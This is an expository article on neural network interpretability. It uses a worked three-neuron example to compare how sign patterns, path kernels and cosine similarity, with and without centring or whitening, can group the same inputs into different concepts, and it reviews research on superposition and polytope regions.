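# Whether different measures of internal similarity find the same concepts in a neural network

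## What it means to group inputs by what happens inside a network

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. In much of this work, researchers feed a network many inputs, find a set that produces similar internal activity, and conclude that the network has a concept for whatever those inputs have in common. For example, if photographs of dogs all produce one kind of internal activity and photographs of bicycles produce another, the network presumably has something like a concept of a dog. This conclusion depends on how similarity is measured. Researchers use at least four measures, and inputs that are similar under one may not be similar under the others.

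### The parts of a network

A neuron in a neural network multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. This total is the neuron's pre-activation, and the function's output is its activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is "off" when it outputs zero and "on" otherwise.

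A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same numbers and pass their outputs to the next layer. The list of those outputs for one input to the network is the layer's activation vector. A layer with 512 neurons produces a list of 512 numbers, which is a point in a 512-dimensional space called activation space. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody assigns a function to each neuron, so people have to find out afterwards what the neurons do.

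Researchers also often use gradients and clustering algorithms. A gradient lists how fast the output changes when each input or internal value changes slightly while the others stay fixed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the model's sensitivity to each element. A clustering algorithm sorts items into groups whose members are close together, using a rule for measuring the distance between any two items. The researcher has to choose this rule, and most of the difficulties come from that choice.

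### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

In the simplest case, each neuron would stand for one concept, and a list of neurons would be a list of concepts. Some neurons do seem to stand for one concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves of a particular orientation. They tested these neurons in seven ways, including rebuilding the detectors by hand based on their explanation of how the neurons work.

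The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting something subtle that cats and cars share, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

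Researchers call neurons with several meanings polysemantic. These neurons are a problem individually and a bigger one when they connect to each other. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that one connection is effectively 25 connections, which nobody can consider separately.

### Superposition

Why would training produce such neurons? Olah and colleagues noticed a clue in the same classifier. One of its middle layers has a clean car detector. The next layer has no such neuron; the information about cars is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same spot, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network gets by with fewer neurons. The name for this is superposition: a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, along directions that overlap. (A direction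 is a line through the origin of activation space, or in other words a fixed mixture of neurons.)

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect deliberately by training small ReLU networks to compress five properties of varying importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, with their directions at right angles. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, each made up of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

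Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a readout along one also picks up about 31% of whatever lies along its neighbour. This leakage is called interference. If the properties are rare, two neighbours are seldom present together, and a ReLU with a negative bias cuts small leftovers to zero, though it also shrinks the genuine values somewhat. Large layers have room for far more directions, because although a space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, the number at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

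*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example, in which one number stores two properties. Each property is present with probability p, independently of the other, and counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent. The stored number is h = (first property) − (second property), which is positive when only the first is present and negative when only the second is. One ReLU applied to h and another applied to −h read off both properties correctly, except when both are present. Then h is 0, just as it is when neither is present. This happens with probability p², so if each property appears in one in a hundred inputs, the code fails on one in ten thousand. The ReLUs recover 1 − p/(1 − p) of each property's variance, or about 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the properties are.

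Whether a layer "contains" a concept can depend on the method used to read it. Shi and colleagues build this into their definition, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder from a stated class recover every stored value to a stated accuracy.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two concepts in directions at right angles to each other, but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, although the layer has compressed nothing. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a model has a single on/off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the model's average error (its cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error is ln 2, about 0.69. Training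 lowers the error, so it favours the neuron that fires for two situations, even though no directions overlap.

A neuron that fires on "bank" in both the financial and the river sense may simply be responding to the word, before later layers separate the two meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested for this and found that word form was the stronger influence and that superposition could explain only a small remainder. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a real trained model.

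Individual neurons can still be useful units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, which is roughly as few parts as the best alternatives to neurons need. Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons measured activations one step later, after the layer has mixed its neurons' activations together. Measuring there makes the set of parts needed around a hundred times larger.

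*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports six neurons in the same family of model that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Silencing all six changes the probability of the model's most likely next word by 0.42 on average, from an average of 0.57. Silencing any one of them does almost nothing, because the others compensate. Groups like this explained at least part of the computation for 10.3% of the prompts tested, against 3% for a random baseline. That share is modest but may well grow with better search methods. Even in this case, the neurons work as a set, and someone who studied the six one by one would probably have dismissed them all.

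### What researchers look for instead

If a single neuron is the wrong unit, the obvious replacement is a direction. A network might have a direction for "furriness", an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), and furry things would score highly along it regardless of how any single neuron responds. These directions are hard to find because a large layer has infinitely many and training doesn't label any of them.

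Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder for this. It is a second, smaller network whose training task is to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. They trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and their most closely studied dictionary has 4,096 entries. Each entry is a feature, on for some inputs and off for the rest. (Much of the literature, including most of the work on superposition, also uses "feature" for any property that a network represents. From here on the word means a dictionary entry.)

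In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) asked how to "carve a neural network at the joints", and started instead from the inputs. A network transforms inputs smoothly enough that those with nearby activations should have similar meanings, so one can group them first and then look for what they have in common. They ran a clustering algorithm on the activation vectors of InceptionV1 and of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Most of the clusters made sense, with examples including particular kinds of animal in InceptionV1, and strings of DNA code and particular emotional states in GPT-2 small.

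Whichever unit we choose, we can write the results as sets of inputs, which lets us compare them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formally defines a human concept as a set of inputs and matches it against the set of inputs that activate a dictionary feature. A concept inside a network can also be defined as a set of inputs that the network processes similarly, according to a stated measure. Four such measures are in common use.

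- Two inputs are alike if they switch on the same neurons.
- Two inputs are alike if their activation vectors point the same way, regardless of length.
- Two inputs are alike if the same internal parts are responsible for the output.
- Two inputs are alike if they switch on the same features of a learned dictionary.

The four compare different things, although each seems a reasonable reading of "the network treats these inputs alike", and it is easy to see why people switch between them without much comment. The last depends on a second trained network. Only the third depends on what happens after the layer in question, which could matter a good deal. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out that two sets of inputs can lie along clearly separate directions in one layer and still be indistinguishable at the output, because later layers can collapse the difference.

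### A network small enough to check by hand

A tiny example lets us compare the measures with every step visible. The network takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and has one layer of three ReLU neurons, whose pre-activations are x1, x2 and x1 + x2 − 3. Its output is the sum of the activations of neurons 2 and 3. We run four inputs, A, B, C and D, through the network.

| Input | (x1, x2) | Activation vector | Output |
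|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2, 0) | 2 |
| C | (4, 1) | (4, 1, 2) | 3 |
| D | (1, 4) | (1, 4, 2) | 6 |

For A, the third pre-activation is 2 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. For C, it is 4 + 1 − 3 = 2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so the output is 1 + 2 = 3.

Some odd features of this example are deliberate. C is A doubled and D is B doubled, but the activation vectors don't double exactly, because neuron 3 has zero activation until x1 + x2 exceeds 3. Neuron 1 is active for all four inputs and has the largest activation in the layer for A and C, but it isn't connected to the output. The same happens on a larger scale in real networks, where one can read information from a layer that the rest of the network doesn't use. The gradient also differs between inputs. Raising x2 by 0.01 at A raises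 the output by 0.01, through neuron 2 alone, while the same change at C raises it by 0.02, because neuron 3 also passes the change on.

Suppose a researcher studies this network and claims that it treats A and C as one concept. Four inputs can be divided into groups in 15 ways, and the claim rules out some of them. But it rests on a single measure of similarity, and a different measure might have grouped A with B or left A by itself.

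With real networks, the problem is hard to spot by looking at the groups, because two different groupings of the same inputs can both make sense. Black and colleagues clustered their language model's inputs a second time, using only the record of which neurons were on, and again found groups that made sense to a human reader. People also see patterns easily. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the inputs that scored highest along random directions showed a coherent pattern about as often as those for trained neurons. A sensible-looking group is therefore weak evidence that the measure that produced it was the right one. When someone says that a model treats certain inputs as one concept, it is worth asking whether another measure would have produced the same group.

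## Grouping by which neurons are switched on

The simplest of the four measures uses only whether each neuron is on, not how strongly it responds. An input's sign pattern is a string with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off, listed in a fixed order.

In the small three-neuron network, neurons 1 and 2 are on for A and B and neuron 3 is off, so both inputs have the sign pattern 110. All three neurons are on for C and D, so both have the pattern 111. This measure groups A with B and C with D. Comparing the directions of the vectors would instead pair A with C, since C is exactly A doubled. The sign patterns don't support the view that the network treats A and C as one concept.

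### One pattern, one affine map

The reason for grouping inputs this way is that a ReLU network applies the same affine map to all inputs with the same sign pattern. An affine map multiplies its input values by fixed numbers, adds up the results and adds a constant.

A layer's pre-activations are Wx + b, where x is the input, W the weight matrix and b the bias vector. The ReLU multiplies each pre-activation by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. The activation vector is therefore S(Wx + b), where S is a matrix with the sign pattern on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding a second layer gives S₂(W₂S₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂), and further layers follow the same form. The weights and biases are the same for every input, so once we know the sign pattern, we know every S, and the output is one matrix times x plus a constant vector.

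In the example, neuron 3 is off in the pattern 110, so the output is x2. In the pattern 111 it is on, so the output is x2 + (x1 + x2 − 3), or x1 + 2·x2 − 3, which gives the correct outputs for C (3) and D (6). A and B have different outputs (0.5 and 2), but the same rule produces both, so a small change in x1 affects neither.

Each neuron in the first layer divides the input space in two, along the flat boundary where its pre-activation is zero. The three boundaries here are the lines x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 3, and they cut the plane into seven regions. The eighth possible string, 001, never occurs, because two numbers that are zero or less cannot add up to more than 3. In deeper networks, the boundaries of later neurons bend wherever they cross the boundaries of earlier neurons, but each region is still a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

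Inputs with the same pattern always go through the same map, but inputs with different patterns can too. The input (−1, 2) has the pattern 010, and its output is x2, just as for A and B, because neuron 1 has no connection to the output. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes more generally that one area where a network is affine may contain several regions.

### Patterns that differ in one neuron

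The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. It is 0 for A and B, and 1 for A and C. Moving from one region to a neighbouring one normally switches one neuron on or off. Gaines and Bi (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that a region in a fully connected network has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has input numbers, whatever its width or depth. The seven regions in the example have an average of 18/7 (about 2.6) neighbours, below the limit of 4.

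In a network with a single hidden layer, switching on a neuron adds its pre-activation times its output weight to the output. This term is zero at the boundary where the neuron switches on, so the maps on either side agree there and differ more with distance from it. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, one such term usually matters little. Black and colleagues use this to argue that inputs a small Hamming distance apart should go through similar maps, provided that no neuron has unusually large weights.

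This is only an expectation, and the small network doesn't fit it well. Between A and C, the output's slopes change from (0, 1) to (1, 2), and the change, (1, 1), is longer than the original slope vector. Flipping neuron 1 instead would leave the output's map unchanged, yet either flip gives a Hamming distance of 1. A stricter method would compare the maps themselves. Black and colleagues suggest subtracting one map's matrix from the other's and measuring the size of the difference, but this takes far more computation than comparing strings.

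### Counting shared paths

We can also use the on/off states to trace the paths that a signal can take. A path starts at one input number, passes through one neuron in each layer and ends at the output. It is active if every neuron along it is on. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) defines two numbers for each path. The path feature is the input number where the path starts, or 0 if the path is inactive. The path value is the product of the weights along the path. The network's output is exactly the sum, over all paths, of the path feature times the path value.

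Only the path features depend on the input, so it makes sense to compare inputs by their lists of path features. Lakshminarayanan and Singh showed that the inner product of two such lists (multiply matching entries, then add) has a simple form:

similarity of path features = inner product of the inputs × number of active paths they share

The count includes only the shared paths that start at one input number, and it is the same for every input number. A path contributes only if it is active for both inputs, and it then contributes the product of the two inputs' values where the path starts. Adding these products over all paths therefore gives the inner product of the inputs multiplied by the count. This quantity is called the neural path kernel.

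The formula has no biases, so we treat the bias as a third input that always equals 1. A becomes (2, 0.5, 1) and C becomes (4, 1, 1). With one hidden layer, the number of shared paths is the number of neurons that are on for both inputs.

| Pair | Inner product of inputs | Shared active neurons | Path kernel | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| C, D | 9 | 3 | 27 | 0 |
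| A, C | 9.5 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| B, D | 9.5 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| A, D | 5 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| B, C | 5 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

The last two columns differ. C's best match is D by either measure, but A has the same pattern as B and a much higher kernel score with C. The inner product is larger for long inputs that point the same way. Dividing each score by the geometric mean of the two inputs' scores with themselves (10.5 each for A and B, 54 each for C and D) corrects for length, and gives 0.80 for A and C but only 0.50 for C and D. The corrected kernel therefore pairs A with C and B with D, while the sign patterns pair A with B and C with D.

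Counting only shared active neurons doesn't restore the original grouping either. A shares two active neurons with every other input, and the count ignores that neuron 3 is off for both A and B. Ignoring shared inactive neurons matters more when few neurons are on. If two inputs each switch on 10 of 1,000 neurons, with none in common, their patterns agree in 98% of positions, but they share no active paths.

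In a deeper network, the number of active paths two inputs share is the product of the numbers of active neurons they share in each layer (Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024, *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*). Small differences build up across layers, so two inputs that share 90% of their active neurons in each of ten layers share only about 35% of their active paths.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh considered training a very wide network whose on/off states stay frozen while only the weights change. In this network, the kernel determines, up to a constant, how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. Inputs that share many paths are alike in that what the network learns about one carries over to the other.

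### The polytope lens experiments

Researchers clustered sign patterns well before anyone applied them to language models. Black and colleagues credit Srivastava and colleagues, who in 2015 clustered the patterns in the final layer of a small digit classifier. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) ran clustering and nearest-neighbour algorithms on the patterns of image classifiers. Black and colleagues went further with what they called the polytope lens, proposing that groups of nearby regions might be the basic units for describing what a network has learned.

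The first of their three predictions was that a direction with several meanings would pass through several groups of regions, each with one meaning. They looked for such groups with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense clumps of points without being told how many to find. It produced the clusters of activation vectors described earlier. The vectors came from one position in each image for InceptionV1 and from individual tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-2 small. For the second clustering of GPT-2 small, by sign pattern, they used the Hamming distance. In early layers, one pattern cluster brought together "http" and "https". In later layers, another contained various terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Patterns that covered several layers up to the output gave clusters for decimal points, references to figures and tables, and spans of time. Some of the labels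 were guesses, and one ends in a question mark.

This works even though it discards every magnitude, which is a little surprising. Black and colleagues explain that each 1 or 0 is an inequality that the activations must satisfy, and thousands of inequalities together confine the activations to a small part of the space. Much of the information about magnitude therefore survives. Clusters of activation vectors and clusters of sign patterns should also agree to some extent, since the sign patterns are computed from the activations.

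Black and colleagues judged the clusters only by reading through examples. They did not report a score for how closely the two clusterings agreed, such as the adjusted Rand index, so the two may have divided the text quite differently.

They came closest to a direct comparison in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, where they clustered the sign patterns and separately extracted 64 directions from the activations with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates each vector as a sum of non-negative amounts of a few directions. They then plotted how closely each clustered activation vector lined up with each direction, coloured by cluster. Most of the directions seemed to have a single meaning, and the same procedure found such directions in InceptionV1. This counts in favour of directions, because on a strong version of the polytope lens even these might cross many boundaries and change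 meaning as the vector gets longer. But the charts showed only the inputs that lined up best and left out the smallest clusters, and the comparison was again by eye.

The argument for the first prediction also has a gap. If a model places inputs with similar meanings close together, clusters of whole activation vectors will make sense whether or not regions matter. A better test would take one direction with several meanings and check whether the inputs that score highly along it separate into regions with one meaning each.

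The second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Black and colleagues took pairs of activation vectors in InceptionV1 and divided the Hamming distance between their patterns by the ordinary distance between the vectors. (Without the division, vectors that are far apart would have more boundaries between them just because of the distance.) In the trained network, the density was lower within classes than between them, with t(1873.3) = −14.7 and p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶ on Welch's t-test. An untrained network did not show this. The difference was small, and the tiny p-value is mostly evidence that it wasn't a fluke. The difference was larger in later layers, as one would expect if early layers detect lines and curves that are of little use for identifying an image's class. A second version of the test, which moved gradually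 from one image's activations to another's, found only a weak trend in the same direction.

The third prediction was that, if regions determine meaning, stretching or shrinking an activation vector should change the predicted class where the vector crosses many boundaries. This was only partly right. When Black and colleagues shrank the vector, it passed through a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to the origin. They found the shell in every direction they tried, including random ones, but not in an untrained network. When they stretched the vector, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class changed many times. They concluded that boundaries mark at most the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

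The small network behaves a little like this. Stretching A takes it across one boundary, at 1.2 times its original length, and stretching it further never takes it across another. A vector can move a long way inside one region, and an affine map can still take it from one class to another.

Black and colleagues were unsure that regions were worth using. A cluster gives each input a single label, but a sentence may be a question, in French and about medicine at once. They acknowledge that clustering amounts to a dictionary in which only one entry can be on at a time. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, pose another problem because they rescale their internal vectors before most layers process them. If this rescaling can move a vector into another region, training should favour codes that rescaling preserves, such as directions. This objection seems strong, but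 it doesn't rule out regions, because each layer still applies a nonlinear function after the rescaling.

### What training adds

Every ReLU network has regions, even an untrained one with random weights. Lorik and colleagues cite proofs that a random network has far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum, and experiments in which training hardly changed the number. They therefore question whether regions are useful for studying what networks learn, and prefer to work with the set of inputs that activate a given path.

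This is a good reason not to read anything into the existence or number of regions. Their position is more informative. In the boundary-density test, the untrained control network's boundaries were no sparser within classes than between them, so training must have moved them. The control is imperfect, however. In the scaling experiment, the untrained version of InceptionV1 gave nearly the same output whatever the input, which Black and colleagues suspect was a quirk of their implementation. It may differ from a trained network in other ways as well.

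Lakshminarayanan and Singh ran a cleaner test. They used one network only to set which neurons were on, froze it, and trained the weights of a second network that used those on/off states. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, states from a random network gave 67.09% accuracy. States from a trained network gave 79.68%, almost as much as the 80.32% of an ordinary ReLU network. Training the on/off states therefore added about 12.6 percentage points, and relearning the weights from scratch lost little accuracy. But random states were enough for most of the accuracy, and on handwritten digits they came within about two points of learned ones. A classifier that does well on on/off states is therefore weak evidence of learned concepts unless someone has also tested it on random states.

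*The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for sign patterns. They labelled each test image by a majority vote among the training images with the closest sign patterns in the last hidden layer. Across 540 models, with three architectures and four activation functions, this did about as well as the full network when the network was large enough, but noticeably worse when it was narrow or shallow. They explain this by dividing a class score into one part that depends only on signs and another that depends on how far each magnitude departs from its average. By their account, as a layer gets wider, the first part can grow in proportion to the number of neurons, while the second can grow only with the square root of that number.

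They then flipped 20% of the signs in every layer, which reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of chance. Replacing every magnitude with a random number while keeping the signs left accuracy at 93–95% in residual networks (whose layers add their results to a running total). Plain networks lost 32 to 36 points with ReLU, GELU or SiLU, and about 2 with tanh. Göring and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because flipped signs could cause further damage in later layers, whereas in the magnitude test they reset the signs to their correct values at every layer. Those values came from a normal run with normal magnitudes. The result therefore shows that the signs are nearly sufficient once they are known, but not how much the magnitudes contributed to producing them.

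In another experiment, a penalty during training pushed images of the same class towards different patterns. The network still reached 97% accuracy on its training images, but only about 40% on new ones, compared with roughly 80% for similar networks without the penalty. Shared patterns therefore seem to matter for generalisation, although the penalty may have disrupted other things too. These results all concern the classes that the networks were trained to tell apart. It is harder to determine whether patterns also pick out finer, unlabelled concepts.

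Researchers have also recently studied how regions fit together. In *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns* (2025), Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues treated regions as points in a graph, linked neighbouring regions, and divided the graph where it was most loosely connected. The division appeared to correlate with the boundary the network had learned between the two classes. Gaines and Bi found that regions containing data tend to have more neighbours than empty ones. According to *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026), how and when the activation patterns settle during training remains an open question.

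### Choices that change the answer

A sign pattern depends on which neurons it covers. If we leave out neuron 3, all four inputs in the example have the pattern 11 and form a single group. In a real network, two inputs with the same pattern in one layer go through the same map in that layer. A pattern running from that layer to the output also covers everything that happens afterwards. Göring and colleagues used only the last hidden layer for their nearest-neighbour test. Their full pattern for an image transformer includes three sets of signs per block, two of which come from running totals rather than from neurons that switch on and off. It omits attention, which combines information from different positions, because attention weights are continuous. Attention also multiplies activations together, so even with every sign fixed, a transformer is not a single affine map.

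A tiny change in the input can flip a neuron whose pre-activation is close to zero, so nearly identical inputs can have different patterns. The inputs (2, 0.99) and (2, 1.01) have almost identical activation vectors, but the first has the pattern 110 and the second 111. The second has the same pattern as (400, 100), which is far away. A simple precaution is to add a little noise to each input and count how many neurons flip. If the count is close to the Hamming distances between groups, the grouping is not reliable. Another is to leave out neurons whose pre-activations are too close to zero, though this requires choosing a threshold.

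The number of possible patterns is a more basic problem. A layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) describes the number as growing exponentially with neurons and layers. Real networks use only a fraction of the possible patterns, but that is still usually far more than the number of inputs in any dataset, so most inputs will have a unique pattern. Researchers therefore have to group patterns that are merely close, which means the inputs in a group are no longer guaranteed to share the same map, only expected to have similar ones. *REALM* (2026) makes this approximation explicitly, using clustering to merge regions into a few larger ones and fitting a simple model to each.

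Many current networks don't use ReLU. GELU and SiLU are smooth functions that let small negative values through, so a neuron is never completely off. Göring and colleagues count a neuron as on when its pre-activation is positive, which works for both functions and for tanh. This makes the patterns well defined, but inputs with the same pattern no longer share an affine map. For example, a GELU neuron passes on half of any small change when its pre-activation is near zero, and slightly more than all of it when the pre-activation is 1. Black and colleagues mention an alternative from earlier theoretical work, in which each neuron has a probability of being on and the map is a weighted mixture.

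Many language models now use gated units, which pass one pre-activation through a function such as SiLU and multiply the result by a second pre-activation. "On" could refer to the sign of the gate alone, which gives two states, or to the signs of both factors, which gives four. Fixing the signs doesn't make the unit affine in either case, because it still multiplies two quantities that vary with the input. Göring and colleagues tested only small image classifiers and left language models to future work.

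## Grouping by direction

The second measure compares activation vectors by the angle between them. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Making either vector longer or shorter doesn't change it.

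For A and C in the small network, the inner product is 2 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 8.5. Their lengths are about 2.06 and 4.58, so the cosine is 8.5 / 9.45, or 0.90. B and D also score 0.90. C and D score 0.57, A and B score 0.47, and the other two pairs score 0.42. Grouping by direction therefore gives {A, C} and {B, D}, which splits both pairs that sign patterns put together.

### What the measure assumes

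Researchers who use cosines usually assume that a vector's direction determines what it represents and its length only how strongly. This assumption fits the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which every concept is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, and some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric shells, which cosine similarity cannot tell apart because they differ only in length. The weak version is hard to refute, because a failure for one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*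 (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. Cosine similarity treats a vector and its double as equivalent.

Cosines can be informative even when concepts lie on a circle. If the seven days of the week were spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin, neighbouring days would have a cosine of 0.62 and days three apart would have a cosine of −0.90, so days further apart in the week would be less similar. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue more generally that when a concept occupies a curve or surface, the cosine between two points may reflect the length of the shortest path between them along it. They checked the theory's assumptions and predictions on text embeddings and on activations from language models.

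The claim about length is less certain. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a longer component along a concept's direction can mean more of a property, such as loudness, but for something that doesn't come in degrees, it is closer to the strength of the evidence that the thing is present. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared the effects of changing direction and length in Pythia-410M, a small language model. They moved vectors in its middle layers by a fixed distance, either by rotating them in a random direction or by changing their length. The vectors typically had lengths of 15 to 25. Moving them a distance of 1 raised the model's prediction error by 0.368 when they were rotated and by 0.009 when their length was changed.

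On subject–verb agreement, the order was reversed, and changing a vector's length did more damage than rotating it. At a distance of 5 from the original vector, changes of length cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation cut it only to 87.9%. So length affects more than the strength of a signal, at least for grammar in this family of models. Vardhan and Teja found a different pattern in models that use RMSNorm, another way of rescaling vectors between layers. Random rotation also pushes a vector towards mixtures that the network may never produce on its own, which could exaggerate the importance of direction. Black and colleagues' scaling experiment, in which stretching a vector changed the predicted class many times, is another reason to doubt that only direction matters.

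The hypothesis concerns the direction of one concept, but a cosine usually compares whole activation vectors, which mix many concepts. Suppose two inputs share a concept with strength 3, each also has a concept of its own with strength 1, and the three concept directions are at right angles to each other. The cosine between their activation vectors is 9/10, even if the concepts they don't share are the ones that matter for the task.

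### Preparation changes the neighbours

Before computing cosines, researchers often subtract the mean activation vector from every vector, which is called centring. This moves the origin to the middle of the data, and angles depend on where the origin is. Whitening goes further. It multiplies the centred vectors by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. (The four vectors in the example happen to lie in a plane, so whitening applies only within that plane.)

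| Pair | Raw cosine | After centring | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| C, D | 0.57 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| A, C and B, D | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| A, D and B, C | 0.42 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

After centring, A is closer to B than to C, although the network hasn't changed. The mean is (1.875, 1.875, 1), and on neuron 3, A and B are below it while C and D are above it. Subtracting the mean turns the difference in length, which the raw cosine ignored, into a difference in direction. But C's nearest neighbour is still A, and D's is still B, so centring doesn't restore the sign-pattern groups either. The vectors no longer divide cleanly into groups, so the result would depend on the clustering algorithm.

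It is hard to say whether to subtract the vectors' shared offset before comparing their directions. In a language model, the origin is partly arbitrary and a shared offset can make all vectors look alike, so subtracting it seems harmless. In a ReLU layer, however, zero means that the neuron is off.

The argument for whitening is that correlations in the data distort angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies a version of it to the vectors that represent output words, aiming to put concepts that can vary independently at right angles. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the ordinary inner product with another one and finds that angles previously narrowed by a shared direction are then centred near 90 degrees. This is limited support for whitening, because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. Lee and colleagues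 also cite work showing that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even when the concepts behind them aren't independent. Whitening also enlarges the directions with the least variance, some of which may be noise.

### A few very large dimensions

Since an inner product is a sum, we can split a cosine into one contribution per neuron:

contribution of neuron i = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) applied this to language models and found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominated the cosine similarity between any two tokens. In the small network, neuron 1 contributes 0.85 of the 0.90 cosine similarity between A and C but has no effect on the output.

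Suppose the layer had a fourth neuron that output 20 for every input. It would carry no information, but every cosine would rise to about 0.98 or more, and A's nearest neighbour would become B (0.994) rather than C (0.990). Centring completely removes a constant like this, but it can't remove a large dimension that varies.

Both problems occur in real models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors in 21 language models. The average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers the paper focused on. This crowding of vectors into a narrow cone is called anisotropy. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both reached 0.99, but apparently for different reasons. Two directions accounted for 98% of the variance in Qwen3, but it took 3,477 in OPT, which suggests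 that OPT's vectors share an offset and vary in the ordinary way around it.

Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell which of ten languages a vector came from. In the relevant layers of Qwen3 and similar models, the classifiers did no better than chance on the few dominant directions that held 98% of the variance, but scored 96–99% on the remaining directions. A cosine that depends mostly on the dominant directions could therefore group texts without regard to language, even though the layer distinguishes languages almost perfectly. This doesn't imply that the models are defective, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the most extreme cases, were also the best at carrying skills from English to other languages.

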